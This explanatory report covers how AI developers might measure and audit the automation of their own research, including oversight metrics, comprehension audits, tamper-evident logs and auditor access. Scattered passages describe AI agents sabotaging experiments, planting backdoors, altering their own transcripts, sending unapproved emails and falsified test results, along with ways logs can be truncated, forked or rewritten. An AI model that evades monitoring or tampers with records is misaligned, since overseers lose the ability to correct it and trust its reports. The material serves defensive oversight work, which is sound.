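By Chan and colleagues' definition, people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking AI's work for errors. They are most concerned with the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

A company with enough staff and tools to check everything may still achieve less oversight than it has the capacity for, because checking takes time and money.

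Automation can widen the gap between how much oversight AI research needs and how much people can provide. AI agents write more code and run more experiments in a day than people do, and they may make more errors or errors that are harder to spot. If research speeds up, each decision may also matter more. Meanwhile, the company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves.

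Automation can also narrow the oversight gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for review, and a more capable AI system may make fewer mistakes than a person. Agents also leave far more extensive logs than people, and a company can monitor them continuously, which few employees would accept for themselves. A highly automated company could therefore have a smaller gap than one where people still do most of the work.

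There is no unit for measuring the gap, and people disagree about how much research speed is worth giving up for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether the need for oversight is growing or shrinking rather than at its absolute level.

### Seven metrics and their records

The sensitivity ratings below are Chan and colleagues' estimates of how much harm or embarrassment disclosure might cause a company.

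| Metric | Record and calculation | What a change may mean | Sensitivity | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Time-tracking software; share of time spent on each activity | More time directing and checking AI suggests more automation | Low to moderate | Hours don't measure attention or quality |
| Defects in AI-made work | Code history, review records, bug reports; defective outputs ÷ all outputs, for each level of review | A rise suggests a wider oversight gap | Moderate to high | It counts only the defects that someone finds |
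| Subversion incidents | Monitoring alerts, incident reports; number of incidents by severity | A rise suggests that AI needs more oversight | Moderate to high | AI may evade detection |
| Headcount | Personnel records; researchers by team and seniority, and the spread of their performance | A fall suggests more automation and fewer people to check it | Moderate to high | Funding and strategy also affect hiring |
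| Compute by activity | Chip scheduler and agent logs; FLOP used for each activity | A larger share for the company's own use of its models suggests more automation | High | Companies may categorise the same work differently |
| Capital share | Accounts; compute costs ÷ all research spending × 100 | A rise suggests that AI is replacing labour | Moderate | Bigger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |
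| Permission lists | Access settings and policies; a list of actions and the approval each one needs | More actions without review suggest more automation and more need for oversight | Moderate to high | Staff may not follow the list |

The defect rate comes closest to measuring the gap directly. A company would take random samples of AI's work, such as proposed code changes, data analyses and logs of how an agent monitored a training run. For each item, it would record how thoroughly a person had reviewed it, any defects, how serious they were and when someone found them. If the defect rate rises while the level of review stays the same, AI's work needs more oversight than before. The method works better for code than for research, where experts can disagree about whether an analysis is faulty. The company also has to label which parts AI produced, since people and AI often work on the same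 item.

A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine the research process, for instance by sabotaging an experiment or inserting a backdoor into code. The number of recorded incidents may rise simply because the company has improved its monitoring. Each incident report should include an assessment of whether the system was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

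Chan and colleagues warn against assuming that a growing research staff means little automation. If AI does nine tenths of the work, the remaining tenth limits the company's progress and people who can do it become more valuable, so headcount may increase even as automation advances.

A company's compute accounts give the total for the compute metric, but someone still has to categorise the jobs. Comparing the company's own use of its models with its customers' use helps separate automation from ordinary growth. Capital share, the fraction of spending that goes to computing, is easier to calculate but harder to interpret, because it can rise without any increase in automation. A developer that spends $8 billion on research computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89%, even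 if its researchers work as before.

A permission list describes policy, which may differ from practice, so an auditor should compare it with transcripts and approval times. For example, a person who approves a thousand-line change in five seconds probably hasn't read it.

### Review time and defects read together

Suppose a hypothetical company has 200 researchers, who each work 160 hours a month.

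| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing AI-written code | 10% (3,200 hours) | 15% (4,800 hours) |
| AI-written changes reviewed | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Changes in which reviewers found a defect | 5% (200) | 3% (480) |
| Review time per change | 48 minutes | 18 minutes |

Staff spend 50% more time in total on review, and they find defects in a smaller share of changes. Each figure looks reassuring alone, but staff spend less than half as long on each change, so the lower defect rate could mean either that AI writes better code or that reviewers miss more.

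To estimate how many defective changes reviewers miss, an auditor could pick 400 of July's changes at random, as the AI first submitted them, and have engineers spend 48 minutes reviewing each. If the engineers found defects in 24, the rate would be 6%, or about 960 of the month's 16,000 changes. The original reviewers found defects in 480, or 3%, so they would have missed about half. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 9%, but even 4% is higher than the reviewers' rate. This review would take 320 hours, or two engineers working for a month.

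### What Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic cautioned that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was probably smaller than the poll's estimate.

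METR (2026) estimated how much more productive researchers would be if they produced eight times as much code. Its simplest model raises the increase in code to the power of the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share was half, researchers become 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Allowing for AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code reduced the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. These figures assume that AI doesn't help with other tasks, so they would be too low if it does. They could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job. If it needs twice as many lines, for example, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the simple model makes researchers twice as productive.

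Staff surveys have their own problems. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Claude "led" about 26% of the research work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. These ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude worked at the level of collaborator or higher on more than 90% of the work and was fully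 autonomous on none of it.

To produce the 26% figure, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. An outside auditor could repeat this on a sample with human graders to check whether Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own contribution.

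IT之家 reports that Anthropic's live monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 agent actions in August, out of more than a billion. That comes to over 21,000 blocked actions. Staff read about 50 transcripts a week, drawn from about 100,000 that a separate system had flagged. Anthropic also measured how it divided its compute between AI development and safety research during one week in July. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety research's share of compute does not directly measure effort.

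OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' working time instead. Total agent time was lower than total human time before June, but by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents became more successful at tasks of several levels of difficulty, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a very small part of agents' work.

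Agents account for about three quarters of the combined working time of agents and people at OpenAI, while Anthropic's figure of 26% is the share of work that Claude led. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI is three times as automated. Working time also doesn't show how much the work contributed, since an agent can spend an hour on a failed attempt while a person chooses the right experiment in five minutes. Anthropic's own figures are much higher when they count other kinds of involvement, as Claude wrote over 80% of the code and at least collaborated on over 90% of the work.

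Another problem with such shares, raised in a reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog, is that AI changes what work a company does. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Work that nobody would otherwise have done raises AI's share without replacing anyone's existing work.

OpenAI also published a useful example of compute broken down by activity. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, so total use fell by only about 2%. An observer would hardly have noticed the restriction from total use alone, but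 would have overestimated how much research had slowed by looking only at Astra.

Neither OpenAI's report nor Anthropic's three measures include headcount, capital share or defect rates by level of review. OpenAI's report also has no permission list. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, criticise both companies for publishing nothing on whether staff understand what AI produces. They consider the rate of human intervention the closest substitute for that information, but a researcher who intervenes by telling an agent to try again after an error may not have read its code.

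Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers cannot check how it reached those conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

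### When a metric becomes a target

A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, which economists call Goodhart's law. A company can improve its figures without falsifying any records. For example, it can raise the share of code that is reviewed by having staff approve changes faster, and it can report fewer subversion incidents by defining them narrowly or monitoring less.

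Companies may want some of these numbers to be high and others low. OpenAI publicly set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, then announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. Investors and recruits may like such news. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might also be tempted to understate automation because they fear government intervention. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines of code they write, which removes one reason to inflate that figure.

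Metrics are harder to manipulate when they are read in pairs. For example, faster approvals would raise the share of reviewed code but reduce the review time per change. Outsiders could also calculate the metrics themselves from the original records, using definitions that every company shares. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of the data, and Anthropic plans for the independent evaluators it hosts to monitor metrics such as its own three. The company should keep the individual entries behind each figure so that an auditor can recalculate it under a new definition.

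### Which value should trigger action

Bodkin and colleagues ask which value of these metrics would mean excessive risk, and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed one. Both companies' safety frameworks define thresholds by the effects of automation. Anthropic's refers to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Applying Anthropic's threshold requires estimating how much a given gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress.

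Estimates differ widely on how much staff productivity must rise to double the pace of progress. Anthropic thought it would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed, or about 40-fold using the poll's figure of four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the necessary speed-up in researchers' work at about five times. A fourfold gain is therefore close to the threshold on Redwood's estimate but far from it on Anthropic's. Part of the disagreement arises because productivity and speed of work aren't quite the same quantity.

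In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR couldn't tell whether they had, even with extensive access, which limits the threshold's use as an early warning.

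A fixed value would also be hard to choose because progress may not follow the metrics smoothly. AI could do nearly all the work at a company while people still limit the overall pace by choosing the research direction. If AI then took over that choice, the share of automated work would barely change, but progress might accelerate sharply. Most of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed value is therefore easier to defend as a trigger for an investigation than as the boundary between safe and dangerous research.

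### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a threshold based on people instead: development should continue only if the staff responsible can show that they understand what AI has built. A comprehension audit examines one contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. It would work as follows:

1. Auditors choose a contribution at random or because the records suggest weak review. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the staff responsible.
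2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that staff have little time to learn what they should already know. The company proposes who attends, and the auditors check the names against the contribution's history.
3. The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Staff explain how the contribution works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
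4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

Staff need a deep understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the findings and analysis. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone can answer questions about each important aspect.

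A team fails if it shows one critical gap in understanding or a pattern of poor answers in an important area. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

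Records remain important because auditors want to know what staff understood when they approved the work. A design note written that week is better evidence of this than a fluent explanation given two months later.

The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

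Bodkin and colleagues present data on code review in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations as evidence that human attention is declining. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. But reviewers may be as active as before and have more code to read, since the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code would lower the rate to about 35%. Open-source projects also differ from frontier developers, whose staff work under different incentives. Still, some researchers at those companies describe a similar change, including OpenAI's Daniel Selsam, who has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

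Employees might cram for the meeting or rehearse answers, but the short notice and follow-up questions should make this difficult. Staff might also be blamed for systems that their managers pushed them to automate, so Bodkin and colleagues want a ban on retaliation and don't want the audit to affect performance reviews. Auditors may depend on the company for income or access and hesitate to fail it, which is a harder problem. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues suggest is a law requiring outside audits by an auditor the company doesn't choose.

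Some researchers want to automate AI research fully, with AI systems checking the work. Bodkin and colleagues reply that human oversight should remain until someone makes a strong case that AI review is adequate. A team could still understand its design perfectly and miss a backdoor that an agent had hidden in one line of code. Bodkin and colleagues present the audits as an early warning and a brake, to be used alongside technical controls on agents.

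No frontier developer has tried a comprehension audit. The proposed pilot would have two auditors carry out at least 22 audits over three months, using about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time. The auditors would grade separately, and the pilot would count as reliable if they agreed at least 90% of the time. If they found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

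## Showing that a record has not been altered

A design note written in the week of an approval is useful evidence only if nobody has rewritten it since. Cryptography can reveal such changes, but an unaltered record may still be false or incomplete, so an auditor has to check accuracy and completeness separately.

| Property | Example of a fault in a release log | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
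| Complete | There is no entry for a release that skipped the gate | A deployment record that someone else wrote |
| True when written | An entry says a test passed when it had crashed | The raw test output, or a repeat of the test |
| Unchanged since | Someone later changes a score from 38 to 30 | A fingerprint of the original log, held outside the company |
| Attributable to its author | An engineer types the head of safety's name under an approval | A digital signature |

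Cryptography mainly helps show whether a record has changed and who signed it. The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key, but not what the signer read or understood.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of weak attribution. A firm's policy requires a person to approve each outgoing attachment through an authorisation server, which issues signed permissions. An agent emails a document to a press address, and its chat interface logs a confirmation under an employee's account. The email broke the policy, because the server has no record of a permission for it and the confirmation shows only that the agent's own software recorded an event under the employee's name.

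### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor who keeps a file's hash can later check whether the company has handed over the same file.

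A hash chain extends this to a whole log. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here H is the hash function, e_i is the new entry, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The example below uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters. In it, a safety framework requires extra safeguards if a model solves 35 or more tasks, and someone changes the first entry from 38 to 30 after the release.

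| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 9 March: the model solves 38 of 100 tasks | 7c1e | b052 |
| 2. 12 March: the head of safety approves release | 41f9 | e83a |
| 3. 16 March: the release goes live | d6a0 | 2c77 |

The edit changes the first hash, and therefore the second and third, because each hash is part of the input to the next. If the editor leaves the old hashes in place, the first entry no longer matches its hash. But an editor who controls the log can recalculate all three, and the new chain will be consistent. Only someone who kept the original final hash, d6a0, can detect the change. The company therefore has to give the newest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or a time-stamping service, before anyone has a reason to alter the log.

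The outsider should also keep a count of the entries. If someone deletes the release from the end of the log, the two remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening AI-assisted genome design, warns that a log shortened this way looks the same as one that was always that length.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these weaknesses on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. They edited or deleted an entry at each of ten positions. The hash chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, where there was no later hash to check against. They also created ten forks, in which two versions of a log share a beginning and then diverge. Someone could show each version to a different reader, and both would pass a check of the chain. They detected all ten forks by comparing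 them with hashes recorded on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy.

The protection took little time, storage or money. Recording a typical action took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that posting a hash to a low-cost blockchain for every 100 actions would cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions. At those rates, the billion or so actions that Anthropic's agents took in August 2026 would need about 512 gigabytes of storage and $23,000 in fees.

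Lodging hashes less often saves a company money but leaves new entries unprotected for longer. If an agent takes one action a second, lodging a hash every 100 actions leaves entries unprotected for up to 100 seconds. A blockchain is unnecessary if the parties already agree on someone neutral to hold the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it most useful in disputes between organisations that made no such agreement.

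### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain against the newest hash requires every later entry as well. That is slow for a long log, and a company may not want to show the other entries. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The company hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. A seven-entry tree looks like this:

```
                   root
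                 /      \
            h1234        h567
            /   \        /   \
         h12    h34    h56    h7
         / \    / \    / \
       h1  h2 h3  h4 h5  h6
```

Each of the hashes h1 to h7 covers one entry, h12 covers h1 and h2 together, and so on.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 4, the company supplies the entry and three hashes: h3, h12 and h567. The auditor proceeds as follows:

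1. Hash entry 4 to get h4.
2. Combine h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 and h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 and h567, and compare the result with the root lodged earlier.

If they match, entry 4 was in the log when the company lodged the root. The auditor has not seen any other entry.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

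A consistency proof shows that a company has only added to its log. Suppose the auditor kept the root, h1234, from when the log had four entries. The log now has seven entries, and the company supplies h567. The auditor combines the two hashes and gets the new root, which confirms that the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. A consistency proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries needs at most 21 hashes, by the formula in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *RFC 9162*, which specifies a system that browsers already rely on.

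### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate ties a site's name to a cryptographic key, and a browser checks it when connecting to the site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false ones. The logs, which are built as Merkle trees, make such certificates easier to discover.

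A certificate authority submits each certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Under the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, Google Chrome rejects a public certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two log operators. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request.

Chrome rejects unlogged certificates, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log everything. An AI developer has no such outside pressure, because a model works equally well whether or not it is logged. The company could create a similar requirement internally by having its deployment software block any model without a logged approval. An auditor would need to check that nobody can bypass that software.

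Someone also has to read the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how the company missed twelve certificates that a Croatian certificate authority had issued for one of its addresses without permission. The certificates appeared in public logs between February 2024 and August 2025, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare runs a certificate monitoring service for its customers, but its own system did not raise alerts for numerical addresses, and it had left some alerts off because there were too many to review. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, and the authority said it had issued the certificates for internal testing.

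Certificate Transparency has not fully solved the problem of forks either. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could show different versions to different readers, so their specification still treats each log as a trusted party. One remedy is to have several witnesses sign each new root. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) added these signatures to Google's log software. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a design for mobile phone networks in which each witness keeps a copy of the log and refuses to sign if entries are missing or out of order. An AI developer could ask its auditor and its cloud provider to act as witnesses.

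Large public logs are expensive to run. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, had an annual cloud bill of nearly seven figures for its older logs, which held 7 to 10 terabytes each (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). It planned to replace them with a cheaper design by the end of February 2026. An AI developer could keep its log entries private and publish only the roots, which are 32 bytes each.

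### An audit trail for language models

The design by Ojewale and colleagues applies hash chains to the records of a language model. Small programs attached to existing tools send events to a shared log.

| Stage | Events in the log |
|---|---|
| Data and training | A new dataset version, the start and end of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), a saved checkpoint |
| Evaluation | Scores, the tests used and the model version tested |
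| Deployment | The start of a deployment, a change of settings, a wider rollout, a return to an earlier version |
| Operation | Data about requests and responses, a triggered safeguard, an incident and its resolution |
| Human decisions | An approval, a waiver of a rule, a formal statement such as a confirmation that the tests are complete |

Each event in the log includes the name of the model, dataset or deployment it concerns, so an auditor can filter the log and reconstruct one model's history in order. A stricter version for high-risk systems could require approval before every deployment. Software could then search the log for deployments that lacked prior approval.

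The accompanying Python library implements a representative subset of this design. It stores one event per line in a text file, with a SHA-256 hash linking each event to the one before. Developers can attach it to a common training tool with one extra setting, and another component records requests to web services. Managers use a command-line program to enter approvals and waivers, along with the responsible person, the reason and any conditions. A verification function recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

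Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but publish no measurements. The figures from *Agent Flight Recorder* suggest that hashing itself would add little overhead, but they don't cover the staff time needed to connect the library to a company's many systems, or the work of searching millions of entries.

The demonstration shows that the parts can work together on ordinary training code. It does not test whether the log survives an attack, since nobody tried to alter entries, rewrite the chain or bypass the logger. The library also doesn't sign entries or store the newest hash elsewhere, although the wider design allows for both. Without signatures, someone could enter an approval under another person's name. Without an outside copy of the newest hash, someone could delete the latest entries and the chain would still pass verification. The demonstration also doesn't show how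 well the design would work during months of training on thousands of chips.

### Storage, permissions, signed files and hardware

Several other protections can make a log harder to alter or connect it more reliably to the systems it describes.

Write-once storage prevents users from changing or deleting a file before a set date. The large cloud providers sell it as a standard feature, so a developer could use it immediately. Amazon's version has a mode in which users with special permission can remove the lock, and a stricter mode in which even the account's owner cannot, but closing the account still deletes the files. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage and a hash chain sufficient for internal audit, where readers already trust the operator to some degree. An outside auditor should also ask who chooses the files to store and who could close the account.

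Separation of duties means that the people and systems whose actions appear in a log cannot administer it. Companies have long applied this principle to money, for example by having one employee approve a payment and another make it. The technology to apply it to AI agents also exists. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, keeps its log on a different machine from the agents. This matters because an agent with enough access can alter its own transcript, as happened during OpenAI's July 2026 incident. Permissions alone may not be enough at a frontier developer, where agents write much of the code. If an agent can change the logging software, someone independent of the agent's task needs to review the change.

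Signed provenance links a finished file to its origins. When software engineers build a program, the build system can sign a statement that names the exact source code and contains a hash of the result. Tools for this are widely used. For AI models, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025. A customer can use it to check that downloaded weights are the ones the developer signed. Within a company, signed statements could connect a tested checkpoint to the released model. Statements about training data are harder to trust, because a valid signature doesn't show that the developer used the data named in the statement. Re-running parts of the training would test that.

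Hardware attestation could show which software a machine was running. A chip with a built-in secret key hashes the software when the machine starts and signs the hash. An auditor compares that hash with the hash of an approved version. Server chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia already support forms of this. Apple uses it for some of its AI services, where an iPhone sends a request only to a server whose software appears in a public log.

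Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as future work, attesting the gateway through which an agent's actions pass, which would make it harder to switch off the logger unnoticed. Attestation is less reliable, however, when the company itself is under suspicion. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from an Intel server. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer with its own data centre has.

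### Events that nobody logged

None of these protections shows by itself that a log is complete. Zhao proves this for a simple case. An agent sends two approved emails and then an unapproved one, but logs only the first two. The log would be identical if the agent had sent only those two, so no method that uses only the log can distinguish the two cases. A mail server run by another team would have a record of the third email.

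One unapproved email disproves the claim that a person approved every email, if the record of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out any unlogged emails. If a record is lost, the auditor may be unable to reach either conclusion. For example, if the approvals for one hour have disappeared, an email from that hour without an approval does not prove a violation. Zhao proposes that the auditor report the lost log as a separate fault.

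Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested real harnesses, the programs that run an agent, carry out its tool calls and usually write its transcript. They added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a second log, written outside the harness, exposed every fault.

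The second log recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, as well as the processes started and files changed on the machine. Software compared it with the transcript in both directions to find missing and invented text. In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for this comparison before collecting any transcripts. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented text in 84 unaltered transcripts. The AI model that was best at telling altered transcripts from genuine ones detected only 49% of alterations in an earlier set. Panels of three people detected 37%.

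Accidental gaps are also common in some software. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, rejected replies that contained several tool calls and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this or a similar fault affected 19, although the transcripts looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework. They used an AI model to classify the frameworks from their source code, and a second model gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

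The tests used tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works on agents that run for days. The method also needs an honest operator or an outside copy. Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own records of 708 calls, and all of them matched the second log exactly. That check would be less useful at OpenAI or Anthropic because their internal agents mostly use the company's own models, which makes the provider and the operator the same company. Another party would have to hold the second log or its hashes.

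### False entries and compromised machines

A hash chain protects an entry from later alteration, whether or not the entry was true when it was recorded. Dai and colleagues altered a harness so that it changed the output of a failed test into a pass before the model saw it. The false result therefore appeared in both the transcript and the log of traffic to the model. In all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change, the researchers could still detect the change because the operating system had separately recorded that the test process failed. To check whether an entry is true, an auditor needs evidence from as close as possible to the event.

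If an attacker takes over the machine that writes the log, nobody can trust the entries from that point on. The auditor can still check earlier entries if the company had already stored their hash elsewhere. To recover altered entries, the auditor also needs a copy of the log from another machine, because a hash can only show that entries have changed. The auditor may need other evidence to establish when the attacker gained control, and until then cannot tell which entries are safe to use.

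To narrow these gaps, Zhao recommends designating a second source of records, such as an email gateway, for every type of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records. Standards do not yet ensure this. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records for agents. But its minimum list of fields omits details an auditor would need to match an email to an approval, such as the recipient. Conversations in a corridor or on a private phone usually have no second source of records.

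### Deleting personal data

Privacy law can require a company to delete personal data, but a tamper-evident log exposes any deletion. The usual solution is to keep the personal data in a separate store and put only its hash in the log, so that the company can delete the data without breaking the log's hash chain.

A plain hash may not hide data such as phone numbers well enough. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, and an ordinary graphics card can calculate billions of hashes a second, so someone with the log could try every number and find the match within seconds. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each number before hashing it, and destroying that value when it destroys the data.

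Another method is to encrypt the data and later destroy the key. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the outcome of each decision. It also logs the deletion, so the chain remains valid. The company has to destroy every key that could recover the data. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so a deleted entry key can be recreated as long as the batch key exists. Destroying the batch key would make all the other entries in the batch unreadable too, unless the company had re-encrypted them first.

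Whether these methods satisfy the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is unsettled. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person. The time of a request and the account name may be enough to identify someone even after the message is gone.

A company could also use privacy as an excuse to remove embarrassing entries. If the log records each deletion, the auditor can ask who authorised it and compare its date with the retention schedule. The auditor still cannot check whether the deleted text contained personal data or a warning about a model.

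## Giving auditors access to confidential records

Auditors need permission to read a company's records, but the records that reveal most about safety are often the ones the company most wants to keep secret. For example, a compute log that could expose a hidden training run also reveals how the company trains its models, and an attacker could learn how to get past a safeguard by reading a transcript of it failing.

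Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors confidential records. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the product of a very expensive training run, and a rival that learns the training method can copy that method. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen. An auditor who works for several companies might carry ideas between them, even by accident. Export controls can bar foreign nationals from some information, and a document shared with an auditor may later become evidence in a lawsuit. Audits also take up staff time and can delay a release.

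Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

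A company's own summary may leave out what an auditor would consider important. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety threshold refers to that factor, as two years of progress in one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the private version but did not indicate how close the estimate was to the threshold.

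### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each adding to the access granted at the level below. Auditors at the lowest level mostly trust what the company tells them, while those at the highest assume that it may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Records opened | Duration | Can detect | Can miss | Cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
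| 1. Limited | Several model versions through an API, chain of thought, an overview of safeguards, organisation chart, written statements | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already achievable |
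| 2. Moderate | Also samples of training and test logs, compute records, release decisions, past incidents, some training data, staff interviews | Months at least | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; long-running concealment | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
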